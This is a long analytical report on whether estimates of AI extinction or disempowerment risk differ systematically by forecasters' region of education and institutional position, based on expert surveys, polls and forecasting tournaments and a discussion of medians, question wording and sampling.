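# Do estimates of AI risk vary with forecasters' region and institutional position?

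## What an estimate of AI risk is and when group differences count as systematic

For more than a decade, researchers, pollsters and forecasting organisations have asked people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause serious harm, including human extinction. Some ask scientists who work on AI, some ask the general public, and others ask people with a record of good predictions. When the question is precise enough, each answer is a risk estimate, a stated probability that a defined harm from AI will occur by a given date.

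Estimates of AI risk are far apart. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues quote those figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* beside their own survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, where the median was 5%. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

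The figures above can't show whether nationality or employer affects estimates of AI risk, because they don't all refer to the same event. People in some countries may be more hopeful about technology, and people whose salaries depend on AI may play down its dangers, but testing either explanation would require comparable estimates. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Respondents to the survey of AI authors estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the most general version of the question had no deadline. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction.

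The choice of harm can reverse the order of the groups. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about a disaster much smaller than extinction, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster gave a probability of 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for extinction but a higher one for this event, so the label "optimists" doesn't fit them well.

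### Four measures of "AI risk"

News stories about what a group thinks of AI risk draw on at least four kinds of measure, and often slide between them.

A probability is a number attached to a defined event, while a concern rating records how much worry a respondent thinks something deserves, usually on a scale of a few words. Grace and colleagues used such a scale for eleven scenarios, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. They point out that a scenario can be rated highly because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the ratings don't show which.

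Unprompted mentions show what comes to mind first. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories and put 3.4% under existential risk. That figure depends somewhat on how they drew the categories, since "alignment and control" took another 4.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Finally, some questions measure support for a policy. In the survey of AI authors, 70% wanted society to give research on AI safety a higher priority than it has now.

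One person can give answers about AI risk that seem to conflict but don't contradict each other. Suppose Ana, a machine translation researcher, puts a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction by 2100. When asked how concerned she is about this, she ticks "a little" because the event feels remote from her life. When asked what worries her most about AI, she writes "fake videos before elections". She also opposes any slowdown in AI research because she hopes it will produce new medicines. A reporter could use these answers to present Ana as an alarmed expert, a relaxed expert, an expert on misinformation or an opponent of regulation.

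O'Donovan and colleagues offer their 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives, and as evidence about researchers' priorities, it is one. But it doesn't conflict with a median probability of 5%, because a researcher can give that probability and still worry more about jobs. They also object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think doing so treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that every AI policy already rests on guesses about the future, so it is better to hear the guesses of informed people. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on the 5% as a forecast. It matters less for comparing groups, which requires only that they answer the same question, not that their answers be accurate.

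### Surveys, polls and tournaments

In an expert survey, researchers send a questionnaire to everyone on a list, such as people who have published at certain conferences. The answers are quick opinions. The survey of AI authors, for example, covered dozens of topics in an estimated 16 minutes. The results can represent the people on the list if those who reply think like those who don't. Results from a list of people who published at conferences cannot represent engineers who never publish, or the lawyers and officials who work on AI policy.

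Public polls are meant to represent the adults of one country, and their quality depends on the panel that supplies the respondents. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain through the online platform Prolific. In its key question, respondents wrote in their own words what they thought was most likely to cause human extinction. This measures which risks come to mind, and Rethink Priorities notes that free recall and rating lists suit different research questions. The difference between a poll result of this kind and an expert's probability is therefore not a valid measure of the gap between public and expert views.

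Forecasting tournaments involve fewer people and more work. In the 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make forecasts every month. Tournaments collect considered probabilities for carefully defined events. But the organisers choose the participants, so applying the median forecast of a tournament's experts to AI experts in general requires further argument.

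### Medians, means and round numbers

Researchers usually report a group's view as the median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. The mean, or ordinary average, can be very different. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the answers of the 1,321 AI authors who received the general extinction question. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

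The mean and median differ because the answers are lopsided. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16%. If the last person had answered 12% instead, the mean would fall to 6% and the median would stay at 5%. The median therefore describes a typical respondent, while a worried minority can pull the mean well above it. Comparing one group's mean with another's median will show a gap even if the two groups are identical.

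People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, so the median usually falls on one of these, and a small shift in answers can make it jump to another. In the survey of AI authors, 47% of those who answered the general wording gave 10% or more, and the median was 5%. Another random subset of 661 people answered a question about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In that group, 51% gave 10% or more, and the median was 10%.

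A shift of four percentage points among respondents doubled the headline figure. With samples of this size, chance would produce a shift that large about one time in ten. The direction is also odd, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so it cannot be more probable than the disaster itself. When two groups have medians of 5% and 10%, it is worth checking what share of each group answered 10% or above before concluding that one is twice as worried.

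Wording experiments give some reason to wonder whether people who write "5%" mean something far smaller because they have no feel for tiny probabilities. AI Impacts argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is persuasive for the median but less helpful for the lowest answers, since 1% could stand for almost any smaller probability.

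### Timing and danger

A single probability bundles together several beliefs. The simplest way to unpack it is to ask whether very capable AI arrives by the date in question, and how likely the harm is in each case:

P(harm by the date) = P(very capable AI by then) × P(harm given such AI) + P(no such AI) × P(harm otherwise)

Here P means "the probability of". The second half of the sum accounts for the damage that weaker AI could also do, for instance if terrorists used it.

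Suppose one person thinks very capable AI is 80% likely by 2100 and would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe. Another thinks it is 40% likely and would carry a 10% risk. Both put the risk without such AI at 0.5%. Their total estimates are 4.1% and 4.3%, so a survey that asked only for the total would show them nearly agreeing, even though they differ by a factor of two on both how likely such AI is and how risky it would be. People who agree on the likelihood can also give very different totals. If a third person also thinks such AI is 80% likely but puts the risk at 0.5% with or without it, their total is 0.5%, about an eighth of the first person's, and the difference comes entirely from how dangerous they think the AI would be.

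Real forecasts allow a rough test of how much timing can explain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

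Suppose two people agree that the risk is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slower, and treat these as the only possible scenarios, which is a simplification. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and gets a total risk of 3.6%, while the other gives it 80% and gets 8.4%. Whatever chance they give rapid progress, their totals must lie between 2% and 10%, so a gap of more than fivefold would require some disagreement about how dangerous the scenarios are.

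Superforecasters and experts roughly agree on when powerful AI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) in 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert did. Today, a belief that powerful AI is far away does not look like a good explanation for superforecasters' low extinction estimates, though it may have been a better one in 2022.

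An estimate of AI risk also depends on the deadline in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe this century. On a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group said 40%. Both the harm and the deadline changed between the questions, so the comparison can't show which of them narrowed the gap. It does show that the size of the gap can only be stated for a specific harm and deadline.

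### Testing for a systematic difference

A difference between groups is systematic if it recurs across samples, years and question wordings and is larger than chance would produce. In practice, this means checking whether the groups answered the same question, whether researchers recruited them in comparable ways, whether the difference has appeared more than once, and whether it is large compared with the disagreement within each group.

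The Harvard audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, some 34 points above the mean for AI authors. That gap is large enough to count as systematic, but the comparison fails the other criteria. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the organisers added a parenthetical phrase to the question, offered ranges where the original let people type any number, and asked it more than two years later. Most importantly, the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, so their answers that evening are not evidence about the views of Harvard or Americans in general.

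A difference between groups can be statistically significant but small. In Kauk's analysis, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) among the AI authors was 23 percentage points. Suppose two groups of 400 such researchers had means five points apart. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so it would count as statistically significant. But it would be only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and guessing a researcher's group from their answer would be only slightly more accurate than guessing at random.

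Percentage points can also understate a difference between small probabilities, so these need to be compared by ratio as well. The tournament's 0.38% and 3% are less than three points apart, which looks trivial next to a spread of 23 points, but the second is about eight times the first. That ratio matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Comparisons between groups assume that the labels describe the groups accurately. "Industry" and "academia" describe employers, while "AI safety" and "computer vision" describe fields. Companies employ safety researchers, and universities employ people who have never thought about catastrophe, so we can't infer a forecaster's field from their type of employer. If staff at a safety organisation give high estimates, the cause might be the organisation, the subject they study, or the beliefs that led them to apply for the job.

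"Region" is just as ambiguous. Grace and colleagues sorted respondents by where they took their undergraduate degree, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues asked for country of work. Someone who studied in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian in the first survey and American in the second, and neither label indicates citizenship. A difference by place of education might reflect schooling, the culture someone grew up in, or the kind of person who publishes at international conferences, so it does not by itself show what people in a country think.

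## AI researchers in different regions

The main source of regional risk estimates from AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose 2023 round supplied the 5% median for AI authors quoted above. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. In a later FAQ, AI Impacts lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the regional figures stop at 2023.

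Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect very capable AI sooner than other researchers do. They also rate it as more dangerous on some questions but not on others.

### Who takes part and what they answer

The survey team builds its invitation list from publication records. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to authors who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2022 round went to a random half of those authors, and 738 took part. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the added venues held much the same opinions as the rest.

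Three of the survey's questions matter for comparing regions:

- **Timing.** When will high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) be feasible? HLMI means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Value.** Assume that HLMI will exist at some point. How likely is each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? The five answers must add up to 100%.
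- **Extinction.** How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? Each respondent sees one of three wordings at random: the general one, the one about loss of human control, or one limited to the next 100 years.

The survey groups respondents by the region where they did their undergraduate degree. In the regional breakdown of the 2023 timing question, 624 respondents had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere.

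*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) uses the same label as a stand-in for nationality and warns that it may misclassify up to 20% of people. Such errors tend to hide differences rather than create them. If a fifth of each group belonged in the other, a true gap of 10 points between their averages would appear as 6.

### Asia-educated researchers expect HLMI sooner

In 2023, researchers educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. The forecast for all respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Since researchers educated in Asia made up about 39% of the regional breakdown, that date would fit with roughly 2040 for them and 2051 for the others.

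Grace and colleagues report that in all three survey rounds (2016, 2022 and 2023), researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America. The appendix they cite gives no test statistics and plots only the 2023 forecasts, so readers can't tell from the article whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

The figure of 11 years also depends on how the team turned answers into dates. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The team fits a smooth curve through those three points, averages the curves of everyone in the group, and takes the year when the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging both require judgement. A different method could well give 8 years or 15. But the team treated every region's answers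 the same way, so its choices are unlikely to explain why one region's date is earlier.

The 11-year gap between regions is smaller than the gap between question formats in the same survey. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities expected HLMI in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years expected it in 34. The team assigned these formats at random, so each region should have had a similar mix of them.

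Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. In autumn 2019 they wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 289 gave usable forecasts. They defined the milestone differently, as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. AI Impacts warns that changes of this kind make much of the 2019 data hard to compare directly with its own. We therefore can't compare dates between the two surveys, but we can still compare regions within the 2019 survey. Because the gap appears under both definitions, it is less likely to be a result of the wording.

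To isolate the effect of region, Zhang and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates the link between one characteristic and the answers while holding others constant. With gender and years since graduation held constant, Asia-educated researchers gave shorter timelines than North America-educated ones. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 49% shorter. However, their estimate for that model is −0.472 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a smaller difference:

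1 − e^(−0.472) ≈ 0.38, or 38% shorter

The 95% confidence interval in the 2019 survey runs from about 2% to about 60% shorter, so its estimate of the size of the gap is very imprecise.

The 2019 result is also weak evidence that the gap exists at all. Zhang and colleagues tested many characteristics, so at least one was likely to look significant by chance. They say that none of their significant results would survive a standard correction for this, and ask anyone citing the results to mention it. The regional result would hardly be worth reporting on its own, but the 2016 survey had already found the same difference, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

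Zhang and colleagues also ran a fuller version of the regression that added question format, citation counts, type of workplace, familiarity with AI safety and how good respondents expected the technology to be. The estimate for Asia barely moved, from −0.47 to −0.50. They write that only question format was significant in this version, although their table marks the Asian estimate as significant at the 5% level. The small change in the estimate casts doubt on the idea that Asia-educated researchers expected HLMI sooner merely because more of them worked in companies or because they were more hopeful about AI, since controlling for these factors should then have shrunk it.

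The timing gap counts as systematic because it has appeared in four surveys over seven years, under two definitions. But the samples are not fully independent, because all four surveys drew on authors at the same two conferences and the same person could have answered more than one. None of the surveys would have invited a researcher who publishes only in Chinese or Japanese journals.

### The gap in danger depends on the question

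The 2023 results on danger are mixed. The table gives the median answers Grace and colleagues report, by respondents' region of undergraduate study.

| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment (extinction question) | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |
| Extremely good (value question) | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
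| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

(The value medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and different people supply the middle answer each time.)

Asia-educated researchers appear twice as worried as the others in the extinction row, but the most hopeful group in the value rows. Both results come from the same survey, and largely from the same people, since nearly everyone who finished it answered the value question and one version of the extinction question.

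Grace and colleagues do not say which wording of the extinction question produced the 10% figure, but it most likely combines all three. The AI Impacts FAQ gives a median of 5% for people who had thought little about the subject, and describes it as covering the question "with or without further conditions". The appendix lists the same 5% alongside the regional medians, so the team probably calculated them all in the same way. Combining the wordings should not create a regional gap, because the wordings were assigned at random.

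Nor do they report a significance test for the gap between 10% and 5%. Their published figures do allow a rough calculation of how small the underlying difference could be. Across the three wordings, about 47% of all respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. A median of 10% means that at least half of the Asia-educated did so. If they made up 39% of respondents here too, the share among everyone else can have been at most:

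(47% − 0.39 × 50%) ÷ 0.61 ≈ 45%

So the two groups differ by at least five percentage points in the share answering 10% or more, and possibly by much more. Chance would produce a five-point gap only one or two times in a hundred if the medians combine all three wordings (about 2,600 answers), but about one time in twelve if they come from the general wording alone (1,321 answers).

The regional difference in the extinction answers is therefore probably real, but "twice as high" may greatly overstate it, since a small shift in answers can double a median. The variation between individuals is much larger. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint of their article that the middle half of all answers to the general wording spanned 19 percentage points.

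### Why the two questions might disagree

The timing gap seems an obvious explanation. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist when they answer the value question, but must judge whether it will when they answer the extinction question. People who expect HLMI sooner should therefore give higher answers to the extinction question, even if they think HLMI is no more dangerous than others do.

This effect is too small to explain the results. Multiplying a 5% risk by the chance that HLMI arrives can't produce 10%, however early someone expects it. Two of the three wordings also have no deadline, so expecting HLMI earlier would affect those answers only if other researchers doubt that it will ever arrive.

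On the value question, Asia-educated researchers' median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes is the same as everyone else's. It should be higher if they see an earlier arrival as more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare.

The response format is a more plausible explanation. Respondents in general gave higher probabilities when they considered extinction by itself, with means of 14% to 19% across the three extinction wordings, compared with 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. On the value question, the probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a respondent who gave more to good outcomes had less left for bad ones. Asia-educated researchers did give more to good outcomes, which may have lowered their answers for "extremely bad". The extinction question didn't have this constraint.

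Researchers who studied in different regions may also have interpreted the questions differently. The extinction question includes "disempowerment", and a researcher could expect machines to run the world without regarding that as extremely bad. If this view is more common among people who studied in Asia, it would produce the pattern in the table. The published regional results don't separate disempowerment from extinction, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

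The simplest possibility is that medians of round-number answers are too coarse to measure small differences between regions accurately. Two groups can share a median of 5% even if one of them is somewhat more worried. A small regional difference may therefore be missing from the medians for the value question and look larger than it is in those for the extinction question. Comparing the full spread of answers by region would help settle this. Grace and colleagues have released anonymised responses, so if those include region, other researchers could make the comparison without a new survey.

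For now, the evidence of a systematic difference between regions is much weaker for danger than for timing. The published extinction medians by region cover only one year, and a closely related question in the same survey shows no difference. The 10% is therefore not proof that Asian researchers fear AI more, nor is the 15% proof that they fear it less.

Grace and colleagues treat the similarity of answers across regions as strong evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The medians support this conclusion better than they support any ranking of regions. The median was at least 5% in Asia, Europe and North America, and only a very large error in one region would bring its median close to zero.

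### China, India, Japan, Africa and Latin America

Grace and colleagues give no separate results for countries within Asia, such as China, India or Japan, so a high median in one could be offsetting a low one in another. The category is also based on where respondents studied, so the 10% is not an estimate of what researchers working in Asia think.

The survey provides even less information on Africa and Latin America. Researchers educated there presumably fall under "other regions", which had only 72 people in the timing results. With a sample that small, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 12 percentage points either way, and it would be larger for any single continent. The article gives no extinction median for this group and combines it with Europe for the value question. The largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities of extinction therefore provides no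 estimate for China, India, Japan, Africa or Latin America.

O'Donovan and colleagues did record country of work, but they collected worries rather than probabilities.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reviews what scholars and policymakers in the two countries have said and written. It finds that people in China clearly acknowledge long-term security risks from advanced AI, and that an influential minority of scholars there have voiced concern about existential risk. It cites security requirements in which TC260, the committee that leads the writing of China's national cybersecurity standards, tells providers of generative AI to pay close attention to long-term risks. It also cites Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has publicly discussed whether humans and AI can coexist.

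These statements show that concern about extreme risks exists in Chinese scientific and official circles, but not how common it is. Scholars who speak in public are not a random sample, and the phrase "an influential minority" doesn't specify a share of any known group. A technical standard reflects what a committee could agree on, and the committee's members may hold very different private views about the probability of a catastrophe.

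The median of 10% among Asia-educated researchers means that at least half of them gave that figure or a higher one. This could still be consistent with a concerned minority in China, since a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and never mention it in public, perhaps because they work on something else or nobody has asked. Finding out whether researchers in China share the Asian median would require a survey that asks them the same extinction question and records the country where they work. About 400 replies would be enough to measure the share who answer 10% or more to within five percentage points, if those who replied were typical of those who did not.

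## Universities, companies and safety organisations

In the 2023 survey of AI authors, Grace and colleagues found that researchers at universities and researchers at companies both gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. People who work on AI safety for a living give higher medians, from 10% to 30% depending on the survey.

### Academia and industry share a median

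The equal medians are evidence against the idea that company employees generally give low estimates. But medians of round-number answers are coarse, so they could be equal even if the groups' estimates differed.

With a median of 5%, at most half of each group can have answered 10% or more, and about 47% of all respondents did. Suppose a quarter of the respondents worked in industry and the rest in academia. The smallest possible share of industry researchers answering 10% or more is then:

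(47% − 0.75 × 50%) ÷ 0.25 = 38%

In that case, 50% of academics and 38% of industry researchers would have answered 10% or more, and both medians would still be 5%. So the survey is consistent with a moderate gap of about 12 percentage points, but not with a very large one.

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics. On the value question, their median for "extremely good" was 12.75%, against 10%, and their median for "on balance good" was 30%, against 25%. Both groups had medians of 15% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Asia-educated researchers were also more hopeful than others, so some of this difference could reflect where the industry researchers studied.

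"Industry" covers any company employee on the survey's list of published authors, including someone who works on fraud detection at a bank. Probably only a small share of the respondents worked at the companies building the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one industry respondent in ten worked at such a company, and everyone in that group had answered 50%, the industry median could easily have stayed at 5%. The result is therefore evidence about publishing researchers in industry as a whole, but almost none about those at the leading AI companies.

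### Trust in companies

Experts' answers differ more by employer when the question is about employers. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024, and found them through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Even if only 200 of them worked at companies, chance would almost never produce a 21-point gap.

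The two groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so company experts are unlikely to be more trusting in general. Their extra confidence is specific to companies, perhaps because they know how their colleagues work, or because people who distrust AI companies avoid joining them.

Trust is not a risk estimate, though. Suppose a university researcher distrusts companies because they mishandle personal data, but thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. A company engineer might trust colleagues to handle data properly and still believe that nobody knows how to control a much more capable system. The researcher would look more worried than the engineer in Pew's survey, but less worried in the survey of AI authors.

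Pew also asked experts how concerned they were about particular harms, but not how probable they thought those harms were. Of all the experts, 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% about biased decisions. A question about "responsible" companies is likely to bring these kinds of harm to mind too.

These experts were divided more by gender than by employer. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. If the company experts included a larger share of men, gender could explain some of the difference between sectors.

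Pew Research Center received too few replies from people at non-profits or in government to report their views separately. Many safety organisations are non-profits, so the survey can't show how their staff compare with people at universities or companies.

### Professions within one expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows a cleaner comparison because people from different professions answer the same detailed questions. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

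The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of professions on each question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the 32 may reflect real differences. But the same people answered many of the questions, so a handful of unusual economists could produce several significant results. These comparisons provide little support for the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress and company employees are enthusiastic.

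These first rounds covered progress and adoption, such as how much of the country's electricity AI will use in 2030, rather than catastrophe, so agreement on these questions doesn't imply agreement about extinction. With 76 people in each of two professions, chance alone could also produce a gap of up to about 16 percentage points in the share who expect some outcome. Only 20 of the industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), which is too few to say much about those companies.

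Individual panellists disagreed far more than the professions did, so knowing whether a panellist is an economist or a computer scientist would help little in guessing their forecast. A quarter of the experts expected most sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between people accounts for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

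Seniority may matter more than profession. Murphy and colleagues contrast the panel with prominent leaders of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress to describe the state of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", the scenario closest to the leaders' predictions.

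The contrast between the leaders and the panel is suggestive, but the leaders' predictions aren't a survey sample. They come from essays, interviews and posts, where the leaders chose the subject and the wording. A chief executive who expects slow progress may also say little about it in public. A fair test would ask the leaders and their employees the same questions as the panel.

### Staff at a leading AI company

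*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares US adults with staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Employees of AI companies are scarce in the other samples. Anthropic asked 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults mostly the same questions in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

The groups broadly agreed on what AI could already do, but had very different expectations for 2030. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about theirs.

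Those are expectations about capability rather than risk estimates, and the published findings don't include a probability of catastrophe. The closest measure of harm is expected unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong. So staff and the public seem to reason similarly from capability to job losses, but start from different beliefs about capability.

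The same may not hold for extinction. Most people have seen or heard of machines replacing workers, which gives them a shared basis for judging how automation affects jobs, but nobody has comparable experience of losing control of a superhuman system.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of working at Anthropic from the effect of working with AI. Many of the staff write software, which AI does well, while the US adults include nurses, drivers and retired people. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Some of the gap in expectations may therefore come from people's experience of AI in their own jobs. Comparing Anthropic's staff with programmers at other companies, or with academic AI researchers, would better show how much the employer matters.

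### People who work on AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median answer from AI authors in 2023.

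The summit's question did not mention AI as the cause, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind, so some of the 25% may have little to do with AI. But it also had a deadline of 2100, which should lower the answers, while the general question to AI authors had no deadline. Both questions combined extinction with disempowerment, and one person at the summit put extinction alone below 10%.

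Attendees' earlier timelines don't explain the gap. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033, much earlier than AI authors expected high-level machine intelligence. But an AI author who gave such AI a 50% chance of ever arriving, and attributed their entire 5% risk estimate to it, would raise that estimate to only 10% if they became certain that it would arrive.

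Timing also explained little within the group. Attendees who expected AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. In a simple linear model, timing therefore accounts for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in risk estimates.

The summit's attendees are also a highly selected group. People who think the risk is negligible rarely work on reducing it and are unlikely to be invited to a summit about it. The organisers cautioned that the sample probably leans towards people who already take these risks seriously. Some people in the field complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought about AI safety.

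Two earlier surveys show how much estimates depend on which safety researchers are surveyed. In May 2021 a member of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and a charitable funder, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30%, and the mean was about 40%.

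That outcome is broader than extinction, because humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have achieved. Estimates also differed widely between organisations. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70%, while the median was 26% for everyone who named a different employer.

In another survey from around the same time, 75 safety and governance researchers gave much lower estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. The format may also have lowered the answers. Respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. The wording was, if anything, broader than in the MIRI survey because it included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers.

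A median of 10% among safety researchers is only twice the AI authors' 5%, and it equals the AI authors' median on the question about loss of human control. There is therefore no single "safety researcher" figure to compare with the rest of the field. The available surveys suggest that safety specialists' medians are between two and six times as high as that of AI authors, and much of this range comes from who took part and how the organisers worded the question.

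### An older split between expert groups

The association between studying advanced AI as a subject and giving high estimates also appears in an earlier survey. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report their 2012–2013 survey of four expert groups. They asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then asked much the same value question as the later survey of AI authors. The table shows the mean answers for the best and worst outcomes.

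| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 31% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% |

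Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" groups (the conference attendees) and "technical" ones (the Greek association and the most-cited authors). These labels don't fit well because, by their own account, the vast majority of people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work, yet that group gave the highest probability of catastrophe. Its members differed from the others in having chosen to attend meetings about building general AI or about its consequences. They also gave a fairly high probability to extremely good outcomes, so they seem to have expected AI to have large effects, whether good or bad.

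The gap between 24% and 8% is probably too large to be due to chance, assuming answers varied about as much as they did among AI authors in 2023. The smaller gap between the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors could more easily be due to chance. Because the figures are means, a few very high estimates could account for much of either gap.

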